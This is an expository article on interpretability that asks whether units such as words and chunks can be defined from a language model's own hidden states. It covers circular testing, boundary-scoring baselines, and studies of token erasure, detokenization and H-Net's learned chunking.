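# Can interpretable units be defined using the representations of the model under study?

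## What counts as a unit, and how a test of one becomes circular

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model arrives at its output. A unit is a piece of text, or a pattern of activation inside the model, that a researcher uses to explain the model's behaviour. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) similarly defines a unit inside a network as a smaller part "that can have an independent meaning". This covers single neurons, combinations of neurons, and the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active features out of a large learned set.

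Researchers have to choose units before they can explain anything, and this choice is easy to overlook. Attribution methods, which compute how much each unit contributed to an output, start from a given list of units and do not establish whether those units were a good choice. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of the name "Socrates" in the syllogism about mortality. An attribution method may correctly credit that word, but a reader still cannot tell whether the model responded to the word itself, its being a name, its place as the subject of a premise, the form of the argument or the capital letter. Using neurons as the units does not solve this, because a language model represents far more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in representing many features.

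One response is to define units from the model's internal activity, since a model may well divide text differently from a grammar book. Researchers record this activity, group the pieces of text that it seems to link, and report that the resulting units are meaningful. But the way they chose the units may already favour that result, which would make the test circular.

### A sentence of three words and five tokens

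The sentence "Her unhappiness faded" has three words, but a language model receives it as tokens, which are words or word fragments that it takes as single input items. The software that cuts text into tokens keeps frequent words whole and splits rarer ones. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might be split into "un", "h" and "appiness". The sentence would then have five tokens, not counting the full stop: "Her", "un", "h", "appiness" and "faded". This split does not follow the grammar of the word, which a linguist would divide into un-, happy and -ness.

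The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every list, using that token's numbers and those of the tokens around it. The list for one token at one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation or a representation. Llama2-7B, which Kaplan and colleagues used in their main experiments, has 32 layers, so it computes 160 hidden states for these five tokens.

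A boundary is a point between two neighbouring items where one unit ends and the next begins. The sentence's five tokens have four gaps between them, and dividing it into words puts boundaries in gaps 1 and 4 only. Embedding-based segmentation places boundaries by a rule computed from hidden states, for example wherever neighbouring states differ most. Those boundaries won't necessarily fall in gaps 1 and 4.

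Everything described so far involves only observing the model. In an intervention, a researcher changes a hidden state and checks whether the model's output changes as predicted. Kaplan and colleagues took the hidden state at "appiness", the last of the three tokens in "unhappiness". In a new prompt, they asked the model to repeat a word twice and inserted this state where the word would go. The new prompt contained neither of the other two tokens, "un" and "h". If the state represented only the last token, the model should repeat "appiness". In their illustration, the model instead writes all three tokens of "unhappiness".

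### Two claims that need separate evidence

An experiment of this kind supports the claim that the model treats "unhappiness" as one unit, at least at the layer from which the state came. Whether a unit is meaningful to people is a separate question. The answer is obvious for an English word but less obvious for a run of tokens such as ", and the". A model might well handle such a frequent string as a single unit, but hardly any reader would call it a meaningful part of a sentence. Conversely, readers find "happy" inside "unhappiness", even though no token corresponds to it there.

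Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made the corresponding distinction for explanations in general. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. They argue that each property needs its own test, and that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgement. People cannot judge whether an explanation matches the model's workings, because if they understood the workings they would not need the explanation. Human-supplied correct answers do not help either, since they reflect what the model should do, and an explanation should also account for the model's mistakes.

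Usefulness is an equally poor guide to faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with highlighted words and distrust the others, so they would make better decisions even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, keeps the same distinction and adds that every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions, because nobody can observe the decision process directly.

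Evidence for the claim about the model therefore has to come from the model. Researchers often train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain information about the property. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy while relying on different directions in the hidden states, and that accuracy alone does not show which direction the model uses, if any. An intervention gives stronger evidence because it tests whether changing the hidden states changes the model's behaviour.

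Even so, an intervention seldom singles out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which causal methods returned several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Networks contain redundant pathways, any of which may be enough to produce an output, so switching one off may change nothing even though the model had been using it. A successful intervention is best read as support for a unit under the conditions tested, and the same computation could still be divided up in other ways.

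Evidence for the claim about people has to come from people or from some other outside standard. An independent reference is a set of boundaries or labels that somebody produced without using the model under study, such as phrases marked by annotators or dictionary entries. Agreement with such a reference does not settle what a unit is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that a feature may line up with the label "honesty" in one set of contrasting examples and with a different label in another set.

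### Circularity by definition

A test of a unit can be circular in three ways: by definition, by double dipping and by shared source. It is circular by definition when a researcher defines a unit as whatever the model groups together, then cites the grouping as proof that the unit is real.

Suppose the differences between neighbouring hidden states in "Her unhappiness faded" are 0.8, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 (the numbers are invented). A rule that cuts at the two largest differences puts boundaries in gaps 1 and 4. The average difference is then 0.75 across a boundary and 0.25 inside a unit, and a researcher might report that states within a unit are three times as close as states on either side of a boundary. But the two largest of any four unequal numbers, even random ones, have a higher average than the two smallest, so the rule guarantees that states within a unit will be closer on average. The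 match between the cuts and the edges of words is not circular, because the rule did not use words and the cuts could have fallen elsewhere.

Statisticians have studied the same mistake in clustering, which sorts observations into groups of similar ones. In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) generated 100 observations from a single distribution, so there were no real groups, and had an algorithm sort them into three clusters. They then applied a standard test for a difference between the averages of two clusters. Across 2,000 such data sets, the test found differences far more often than its nominal error rate allows.

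Holding back part of the data does not solve the problem here. Gao and colleagues formed the clusters on one part, assigned the held-out observations to the nearest clusters and tested only those observations, but they still found false differences. The held-out values were used twice, first to assign observations to clusters and then to compare the clusters. Their remedy is to calculate how often a gap this large would appear among data sets that have no real difference but would have produced the same clusters.

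In embedding-based segmentation, therefore, testing on new text does not make a result valid if the researcher measures success by the same distances that placed the boundaries. The measure must be one the rule did not use, such as human boundaries or the outcome of an intervention. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) classifies cluster-then-test procedures as "double dipping", and the two faults are not sharply distinct. When the rule guarantees the answer, as with the two largest of four numbers, the result does not depend on the data.

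### Double dipping in brain scans

Double dipping means using the same data both to select units and to test a claim about them. The result then depends partly on the data and partly on chance. Neuroscience provides a clear demonstration. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) examined how researchers select parts of a brain scan. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, typically around 100,000, and measures activity in each. Researchers can't discuss every voxel in depth, so they select some.

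The volunteers in the demonstration looked at pictures of objects from different categories and judged, depending on the task, whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Kriegeskorte and colleagues asked whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, carries information about the object's category and about the task. They first used data from all the scanning runs to select every voxel in the region that distinguished any two conditions at p < 0.001. They split the runs only afterwards, using the odd-numbered ones for training and the even-numbered ones for testing. To decode a test pattern, they gave it the label of whichever of two training patterns it was more similar to, so guessing would be right half the time.

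Decoding accuracy was above 90% for both the category and the task. The team then ran the same analysis on random numbers, which contain no information about pictures or tasks, and got equivalent results, again significantly above chance.

Splitting the data into odd and even runs did not prevent the circularity, because the team had already used all the runs to select voxels. Among thousands of voxels, some will by luck show the same meaningless preference in both odd and even runs, and selecting on all the runs picks out those voxels. When the team selected voxels on data independent of the test data, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for task decoding on the real scans. Category decoding fell to about 75% but remained significant. The first analysis had given both task and category decoding scores above 90%, so the category finding was real but inflated, and the task finding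 no longer had any support.

More careful statistics during selection do not remove the problem. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and to neither C nor D. They correctly located it by comparing A with D, with a full correction for the number of tests. They then tested whether the selected voxels responded more to A than to B. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because voxels at the edge of the region had been selected partly for readings under A that were high by chance.

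Of 134 fMRI papers that appeared in five leading journals in 2008, 57 contained at least one analysis with this fault, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of those 57 papers were wrong, since a claim may not depend on the distorted figure and the distortion may be small. They observed that the fault persists partly because it is "the error that beautifies results". They recommend that researchers either show that the selection cannot affect the later test or select on one set of data and test on another. Researchers who rotate through several splits have to repeat the selection within each one.

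The same error is easy to make with hidden states, because they consist of so many numbers. Kriegeskorte and colleagues note in their supplement that a flat boundary can divide up to n points in n − 1 dimensions in any way, unless the points all lie in a space of fewer dimensions. The hidden states of BERT, a language model from Google, have 768 numbers. If a researcher labeled 700 sentences by tossing a coin, a linear classifier trained on their hidden states would almost certainly separate heads from tails perfectly on those same sentences.

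### Exact measurements, but only a sample of text

Double dipping can occur with a language model even though there is no measurement noise. The same text produces the same hidden states, apart from rounding, whereas a scanner gives a slightly different reading each time somebody looks at the same picture. But the researcher runs the model on a limited collection of text, and a different collection might have led to different units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this finite sample of inputs among the sources of error in any explanation.

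In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) show that the same neuron in the same model can seem to have different meanings depending on the dataset used to interpret it. They collected the sentences that activated each neuron most strongly and looked for a shared pattern. For neuron 221 in the last layer, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. For Wikipedia, the pattern was historical events, or perhaps sentences that begin with a date. The top sentences from novels described people pulling items such as documents, business cards and a walkie-talkie out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

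Neuron 221 was not unusual. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences came from the top of a ranking or from a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions (arbitrary mixtures of neurons), and 14% of the sets of randomly drawn sentences. Neurons therefore did no better than random directions, although the gap between 80% and 14% would normally pass as good evidence that neurons have meanings. Across the four collections of text that the team used, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average.

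Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to two facts. Sentences with similar content lie close together in BERT's representation, so the top of almost any ranking will look coherent. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of that representation. A random split of the Quora questions would probably not have exposed the mistake, because both halves contain questions about songs. If a claim is about a language model in general, independent data means text of a different kind, or at least from a different source.

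### Labels from the same source

In the third form, shared source, the labels used as the standard come from the model under study or a closely related one. For example, a researcher might derive boundaries from a model's hidden states and then prompt the same model to say where the boundaries belong. Agreement would show that the model's hidden states and answers are consistent, but it would be weak evidence of what people find meaningful, because any peculiarity of the model can affect both.

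*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more in their mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, which suggests that a related model should come from another company. It also reports more agreement among accurate models, and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that errors grew more similar as models became more capable.

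Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the effect in language models that judge which of two answers is better. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the judges provide about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Ten judges built from five smaller models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4. Among the leading models they tested, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as judges from the same company.

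These studies concern exam questions and preferences between answers, so their figures may not apply to phrase boundaries. But they make it unsafe to assume that a rival company's model is an independent labeller. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which errors the judges share. If the claim is about what people find meaningful, those examples have to come from people.

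### Scoring boundaries against a reference

Once an independent reference exists, we have to measure how well a method matches it. Suppose a text has ten tokens and therefore nine gaps between them. People mark gaps 3 and 6 as boundaries, and a method marks gaps 3, 5, 6 and 8.

Precision is the share of the method's boundaries that are correct. Two of its four boundaries are correct, so precision is 0.50. Recall is the share of the human boundaries that the method found. It found both, so recall is 1.00. Boundary F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower value, so a method cannot make up for poor precision with perfect recall.

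Cohen's kappa measures agreement over all nine gaps, corrected for chance. The people and the method agree on seven gaps, two that both marked as boundaries and five that both left empty, so observed agreement is 7/9, or 0.78. If the people marked two of the nine gaps and the method marked four, independently of each other, they would both mark a given gap with probability 2/9 × 4/9 and both leave it empty with probability 7/9 × 5/9. The sum of these, 0.53, is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is the observed agreement above that level divided by the most that was possible, (0.78 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), which is also 0.53. A kappa of 0 means that agreement is no higher than expected by chance.

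None of these numbers can be judged alone. A baseline is a simple rule or random procedure that shows what score is reached without the claimed knowledge. Some baselines for the same nine gaps:

| Rule | Gaps marked | Precision | Recall | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method | 3, 5, 6, 8 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Mark every gap | 1 to 9 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Mark every third gap | 3, 6, 9 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
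| Always one gap late | 4, 7 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.29 |

Marking every gap requires no knowledge of the text and still earns an F1 of 0.36. Marking every third gap beats the method. The example favors that rule because the people happened to divide the text into nearly equal pieces, but real phrases and topics often have fairly regular lengths too. Four gaps drawn at random would include both human boundaries one time in six, so a single sentence is very weak evidence. The last row shows a weakness in the scoring that *Text Segmentation Using Exponential Models* described early on: a method that always misses by one position scores worse than one that marks everything, although its output may be more useful.

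Such baselines have long been available. *Advances in domain independent linear text segmentation* used five, including no boundaries, all boundaries, even spacing and random placement. Scores also depend on which boundaries are counted. Counting the end of the text, which any segmenter gets right, raises the method's F1 from 0.67 to 0.75 without changing its output. *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention* (2020) leaves out the final boundary for this reason.

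The number of boundaries a method places may matter more than where it places them. Coen (2025), in *When F1 Fails*, compared ways of dividing conversations into topics on eight collections of dialogue. Changing a single method's threshold, and therefore its number of boundaries, changed a tolerant version of F1 more than switching methods did. Baselines that ignored the meaning of the text were competitive when they placed about as many boundaries as the annotators had. A fair baseline therefore has to place as many boundaries as the method it is compared with. The annotators' number is only one of several possible choices, since people disagree about how finely to divide a text.

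Scores for patterns of activation have the same weakness. In a common test, a language model reads a written description of a feature and passages with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the software behind one public collection of such tests marked more tokens in the wrong passages, where the answer should be no, than in the right ones. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in the wrong passages, reached an accuracy of 0.969, averaged over right and wrong passages. The language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. On 500 further features, a counting rule fixed in advance without that number still scored 0.902, against 0.844 for the language models. Chen asks researchers to report every score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description,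 but does not find that published rankings of features are wrong.

When the units come from hidden states, another useful baseline is to run the same procedure on a copy of the model with random weights, which takes little extra work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this comparison because probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods have all produced plausible findings on untrained networks. If embedding-based segmentation matches human boundaries equally well on the random copy, the match comes from the text and the segmentation rule rather than from training.

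## Words read out of Llama's hidden states

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) tried to list the words that a language model treats as units, using only its hidden states. They studied Meta's Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. As with "unhappiness", the token boundaries often don't match units of meaning. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern".

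Models still handle such words well, so some process inside them presumably combines the pieces. Researchers call this detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the term to a 2022 study, which found neurons that respond to "Libertarian" in a model that received the word as "Libert" and "arian". Feucht and colleagues hypothesised that a model learns an implicit vocabulary during training, made up of multi-token words, names such as "Neil Young" and idioms such as "break a leg", whose meanings do not follow from their tokens.

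### Token erasure

Earlier research had found that a model gathers facts about a name in the hidden state at the name's last token, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars". Feucht and colleagues tested whether this state also stores the token "Star". For each layer, they trained five linear probes, which multiply a hidden state by learned weights to give every token in the vocabulary a probability. One probe predicted the token at the same position, three predicted the tokens one, two and three places back, and one predicted the next token.

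The main test used 5,063 factual prompts that Llama-2-7b completes correctly, each about a subject such as Mount Passel. At the last token of the subject's name, the probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for that token and for the ones before it. The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name, and absent at tokens outside the names. When a name consisted of a single token, the probes recovered the token before it nearly 100% of the time. The same drop appeared at the last tokens of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, and also in Llama-3-8b. Feucht and colleagues called it token erasure and interpreted it as evidence of a mechanism that forms whole words and names.

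The effect does not seem to come from the probes having seen too few names during training. That should also have lowered accuracy at the first and middle tokens, which did not happen. The effect also persisted after the team removed test sequences that were common in the probes' training text.

"Erasure" means only that a linear probe can no longer read the earlier token from the hidden state. In principle, the state at "Wars" still determines that "Star" came before it. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard models of this kind, different inputs almost surely produce different hidden states at the last token, assuming random starting weights and ordinary training by gradient descent. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two inputs had the same state. The probe may fail because a representation of the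 whole name has taken over the state, or because the state holds the old token in a form that the probe did not learn.

### The erasure score

To find units with this pattern, Feucht and colleagues turned it into a number. For a sequence of n tokens that ends at position q, the erasure score is

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ s(t, i) × δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum covers the tokens one and two positions before each position t in the sequence (i = −1 and i = −2). The drop δ(t, i) is the probability that the layer 1 probe gives to the correct token at position t + i, minus the probability that the layer 9 probe gives to it. The sign s(t, i) is +1 if that token is inside the sequence and −1 if it is outside. The separate term δ(q, 0) raises the score when the probes can no longer recover the last token from its own hidden state. Dividing by 1 + 2n, the number of drops, makes sequences of different lengths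 comparable.

Consider "Hawaii" in "moved to Hawaii", with the tokens "Hawai" and "i". Here n = 2, so there are five drops (the numbers are invented):

| Hidden state at | Token to recover | Position of that token | Drop | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i" | "i" | inside | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| "i" | "Hawai" | inside | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| "i" | "to" | outside | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| "Hawai" | "to" | outside | 0.0 | 0.0 |
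| "Hawai" | "moved" | outside | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The score is (0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2) / 5 = 0.22. The minus signs make the rule less likely to cut a word short. If "i" were a sequence by itself, "Hawai" would lie outside it, and the same drops would give (0.6 − 0.7 − 0.1) / 3 = −0.07.

A high score can come partly from something other than erasure. A drop cannot exceed 1, so the two inside drops can contribute at most 2/5 = 0.40 to the score of a two-token sequence. But "storm", as two tokens, averaged 0.716 in one sample of text. By the formula, at least 0.316 of that must come from the probes reading tokens before the word better at layer 9 than at layer 1.

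### From scores to a vocabulary

The segmentation algorithm scores every possible sequence of tokens in a document and ranks them from highest to lowest. It accepts the top sequence as a segment, then works down the list, accepting each sequence that does not overlap one already accepted, until the segments cover the whole document. This is embedding-based segmentation, since it uses no dictionary. To compile a vocabulary, Feucht and colleagues ran the algorithm on 500 documents and kept the multi-token sequences that occurred more than once.

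In a passage about the jazz pianist Thelonious Monk, the segments "dramatic" (0.582) and "twists" (0.555) scored highest, while ", and fast whole" scored near the bottom (0.016). Wikipedia articles yielded 1,808 sequences for Llama-2-7b, including "intermittently", "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota", but also "Eurocop", a piece of "Eurocopter". The 892 sequences for Llama-3-8b look quite different and include "gold medalists", "by per capita income", "may refer to:" and "age of the United Kingdom".

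Feucht and colleagues compared these lists with words, found by splitting the text at spaces, and with names tagged automatically by the language-processing tool spaCy. Neither method uses Llama, so both are independent references. On Wikipedia, 44.9% of the sequences from Llama-2-7b were multi-token words (30.6%) or names (14.3%), compared with about 5% for Llama-3-8b. Recall was very low for both models. The Llama-2-7b list contained 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles, which gives an F1 of 0.03, and the Llama-3-8b list contained about 0.1%.

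Recall is low partly because a word had to come out as a segment at least twice to enter the list. The figure of 44.9% is hard to judge without a baseline, such as the share that random segments of the same lengths would reach. The references are also not fully independent of the rule, because Feucht and colleagues designed the score, and chose layer 9 as its end point, after seeing how the probes behaved on words and names. However, the choice of layer did not inflate precision, which was just as high with the other layers they tried.

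### A mismatch with two explanations

The result for Llama-3-8b could mean that this model has other units, or that the score does not find its units. Feucht and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. Llama-3-8b has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, four times as many as Llama-2-7b, which means that many more words are already single tokens. Its implicit vocabulary might then consist of longer expressions and pieces of code. But the evidence for this comes from the same lists whose quality is in doubt. Feucht and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that there is no authoritative reference to tell whether a sequence scores highly because the model treats it as a unit or because the method has made an error.

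One Wikipedia article, about an Australian swimmer, shows the difficulty. The best segment for Llama-2-7b was "Australian Institute". For Llama-3-8b it was a run of tokens that starts with the full stop of one sentence, continues with "After the Games she commented" and ends with an opening quotation mark. Like ", and the", this stock transition could be a unit for the model without being one for readers, so a list of words can't show whether it is. Llama also has no component that outputs chunk boundaries, unlike models that learn their own, so the remaining way to find out is through interventions.

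### Tests of the inner lexicon

In the same year, Kaplan and colleagues ran their repetition experiment, which they illustrated with "unhappiness", on multi-token words from Wikipedia. With states from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b repeated the word in 64% of cases. For 77.4% of the words, the state from at least one layer worked. No layer's state worked for the other 22.6%, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from what they call the model's inner lexicon.

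Llama's hidden states can also be used to distinguish real words from nonwords made by shuffling the tokens of real words while keeping typical beginnings and endings in place. A simple classifier that compares each state with its nearest neighbours was right 89% of the time at layer 13. When it used the second-to-last token instead of the last, in words of three or more tokens, its accuracy was only 61%. Accuracy should have been nearly as high for both tokens if the model were merely registering that certain tokens often occur together. The classifier's errors included rejecting the rare word "Unitarianism" and accepting "nonwith".

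Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, warn that when a model repeats text from an inserted state, its output can follow familiar word associations rather than the information in the state. A model that receives only the state for "appiness" might guess the rest of the word. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, provided a control by testing arbitrary sequences as well as names. They used Pythia and Phi models and took the names from a standard labelled dataset. From the state at a name's last token, the best models reproduced the exact name up to 65% of the time. For random three-token sequences, the best figure was 9%, even though the researchers had trained the procedure on such sequences.

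In the same experiments, one model reproduced 64% of the names from only the last token's hidden state, and 93% when it was also given the original sentence. Morand and colleagues conclude that models do not generally store the entire name at its last token, but can store enough there to find the name in the text and copy it.

Kaplan and colleagues then looked for the source of the word representation. Each layer of the model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and adds the result to that token's hidden state. The team artificially split single-token words, for example "eating" into "eat" and "ing", and looked for feed-forward results that resembled the whole word. Setting these results to zero in about 5% of the layers reduced the share of words they could identify using the hidden states from 85%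 to 18%. Removing randomly chosen results had almost no effect.

That drop is partly circular evidence, because the experiment used the same measure of resemblance to choose which results to remove and to check whether the word was still there. The test with capital cities avoids this problem because it measures the model's answers, and it shows that the assembled word affects the model's behaviour. When a country's name was split into two tokens, Llama-2-7b gave the right capital 88% of the time. Removing the results that resembled the country's name reduced this to 41%, compared with 74% for random removals.

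### Word assembly at Layer 1

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located this assembly more precisely. They also split single-token words artificially, and used the hidden state that the model computes for the unsplit word as the standard for comparison. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between that state and the state at the last piece of the split word, near the end of the model. A value of 1 means the two states point in the same direction.

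Some ways of splitting a word work much better than others. When Llama-2-7b receives "advanced" as "ad" and "vanced", its next-token predictions are nearly the same as for the whole word. When it receives "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processes the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". A reader would find the second split far more natural, so how meaningful the pieces are to people can be a poor guide to whether the model can combine them into the word.

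Busigin and Pinter separated the roles of attention and the feed-forward network by pairing splits that share their last piece, such as "po" + "or", which works, and "err" + "or", which fails. Because the last piece is the same, any difference between the two must come from the first piece, and only attention can carry that information to the last piece. They copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. At Layer 1 (the second layer, since the count starts at 0), this closed 53% of the gap between the "error" run and the representation of "poor".

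Other pairs share their first piece, such as "fo" + "lder", which works, and "fo" + "od", which fails. Here, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but copying the output of the feed-forward network at Layer 1 closed 53%. Attention therefore first brings a signal about the earlier piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network then combines that signal with the last piece.

Two controls make this convincing. Attention also links ordinary neighbouring words, so Busigin and Pinter repeated the first experiment on pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed 6.2% of the gap, against 50.8% for split words on the same measure. They also checked the model's predictions, because canonicity only compares one hidden state with another. After the attention patch, the failed run's most likely next token matched the one for the whole word, such as "poor", in 27.6% of cases,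 up from 3.5%. With a patch from an unrelated word, the rate was 3.9%.

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues' description of the feed-forward step as retrieval from a lexicon. When they increased the strength of the feed-forward output at Layer 1 from zero to normal, canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They argue that the lack of a jump rules out the look-up of a stored entry. This does not seem conclusive, since a stored entry added at half strength could also have half the effect.

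Finally, they built a probe that predicts from an early layer whether assembly will succeed. They ranked the split words by canonicity, took the top fifth as successes and the bottom fifth as failures, and used the direction from the average hidden state of the failures to that of the successes. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. For Llama-2-7b the probe reached 0.94 on words in isolation and 0.97 on words in Wikipedia sentences, while shuffled labels gave about 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Leaving out the middle 60% of the words made the task easier, so the probe would probably score lower on all words.

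Busigin and Pinter found the two stages in all twelve models they tested, although they take up to ten layers in some models. They could only study words that exist as single tokens, because other words have no whole-word state to compare with. Their study therefore excludes the multi-token words that Feucht and colleagues were looking for.

### Pieces of words as units

*Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) found that models also form units longer than a token but shorter than a word, which a comparison with whole words would count as mistakes. The paper used the same kind of repetition test as Kaplan and colleagues, mainly on Qwen3-30B-A3B and in fourteen languages, but accepted any run of tokens within a word, not just the complete word. The name "Layla", for example, has the tokens "L", "ay" and "la". In the first layer, the state at "ay" produced "Lay",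 and in the fifth layer, the state at "la" produced "Layla". Models typically merged tokens step by step from the beginning of a word, both in English and in languages with much less training text, such as Gujarati.

Mehta and colleagues conclude that pieces of words serve as intermediate units in forming the full word. When they added such pieces to the model's vocabulary, texts in many languages with non-Latin scripts needed substantially fewer tokens, but the model performed slightly worse.

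This changes how we should read the 2024 lists. The list for Llama-3-8b contains "dehydrogen" and "an unincorpor", which both count as errors when compared with complete words. They might instead be beginnings that the model merges before processing the rest of the word. Nobody has tested this in Llama-3-8b, and the repetition test has the weakness that Gong and colleagues describe.

### What is known about Llama-3-8b

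Six of the twelve models that Busigin and Pinter examined use rotary position encoding, a way of representing the order of tokens, and all six assembled two-piece words within the first few layers. Llama-3-8b was not in the study, but it also uses rotary position encoding, so it probably does the same.

Two studies give direct evidence that Llama-3-8b treats words and names as units. Kaplan and colleagues repeated their experiments on it and recovered a larger share of multi-token words than in Llama-2-7b. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) intervened on four models, including Llama-3-8b, to find out how they copy text. The models read random tokens followed by a name, and then the same random tokens again. Just before the name was due to reappear, the team took the output of individual attention heads, the parallel parts of the attention mechanism,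 and copied it into a run that had not contained the name. Copying the output of some heads raised the probability of the name's second token, two steps ahead. When random tokens took the place of the name, the largest such effect was at most a third as large.

Switching off these heads made Llama-3-8b worse at translating and naming synonyms but not at copying nonsense. Switching off the heads that copy single tokens impaired copying but not the other two tasks. Without the token-copying heads, the model could no longer copy a short Python loop word for word and rewrote it in a more compact form.

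Gong and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B, a later version. They split each of 500 single-token words into two pieces, placed each split word in a prompt, and used the hidden states at later tokens to derive a representation of the word. This representation matched the correct word among the 500 in 99.0% of cases, compared with 66.0% for the average of the two pieces' representations. In a separate experiment, they replaced the representation of one multi-token concept with that of another, and the answers of the models they tested shifted towards the new concept.

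Llama-3-8b can repeat most multi-token words from a single hidden state, but the erasure score recovered about one in a thousand of the multi-token words in the articles. The low recall is therefore mainly a failure of the method, not a sign that the model lacks these units. The other 95% of the list remains unexplained. All the interventions started from words, names or concepts the researchers chose, so they could confirm a proposed unit but not discover an unexpected one. None of these studies inserted the hidden state at the end of "by per capita income" into a new prompt to test whether Llama-3-8b would repeat the phrase.

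## Boundaries a model places as part of its own computation

Feucht and colleagues had to infer Llama's units from token erasure. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces H-Net, a language model that places boundaries itself. H-Net receives text as bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. An English letter or a space takes up one byte, and a Chinese character takes up three. Instead of using a tokenizer, H-Net groups the bytes into chunks as it processes them. It learns where to cut in the same training in which it learns to predict the next byte.

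### How H-Net cuts text

An H-Net with one stage of chunking has three main parts. A small encoder turns each byte into a hidden state that also reflects the bytes before it. The main network, which holds most of the parameters, processes chunks. A small decoder then predicts the next byte. A routing module between the encoder and the main network places the chunk boundaries.

For the byte at position t, the routing module multiplies the byte's hidden state by a learned matrix, which gives a vector q(t). It multiplies the previous byte's hidden state by a second learned matrix, which gives k(t − 1). The boundary probability is

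p(t) = ½ × (1 − q(t) · k(t − 1) / (‖q(t)‖ × ‖k(t − 1)‖))

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which falls from 1 to −1 as the angle between them grows. The module places a boundary wherever p(t) is at least 0.5, which happens when the cosine is zero or negative. It always places a boundary at the first byte of a text.

Real hidden states are much longer, but two numbers per vector are enough to show the calculation (the numbers are invented):

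| Pair | q(t) | k(t − 1) | Cosine similarity | p(t) | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 24/25 = 0.96 | 0.02 | No |
| Dissimilar | (3, 4) | (0, −5) | −20/25 = −0.80 | 0.90 | Yes |

H-Net passes only the hidden states at boundaries to the main network. The main network's output for a chunk then goes to the decoder at every byte until the next boundary. The decoder also receives the encoder's output for each byte, so it still has the exact spelling.

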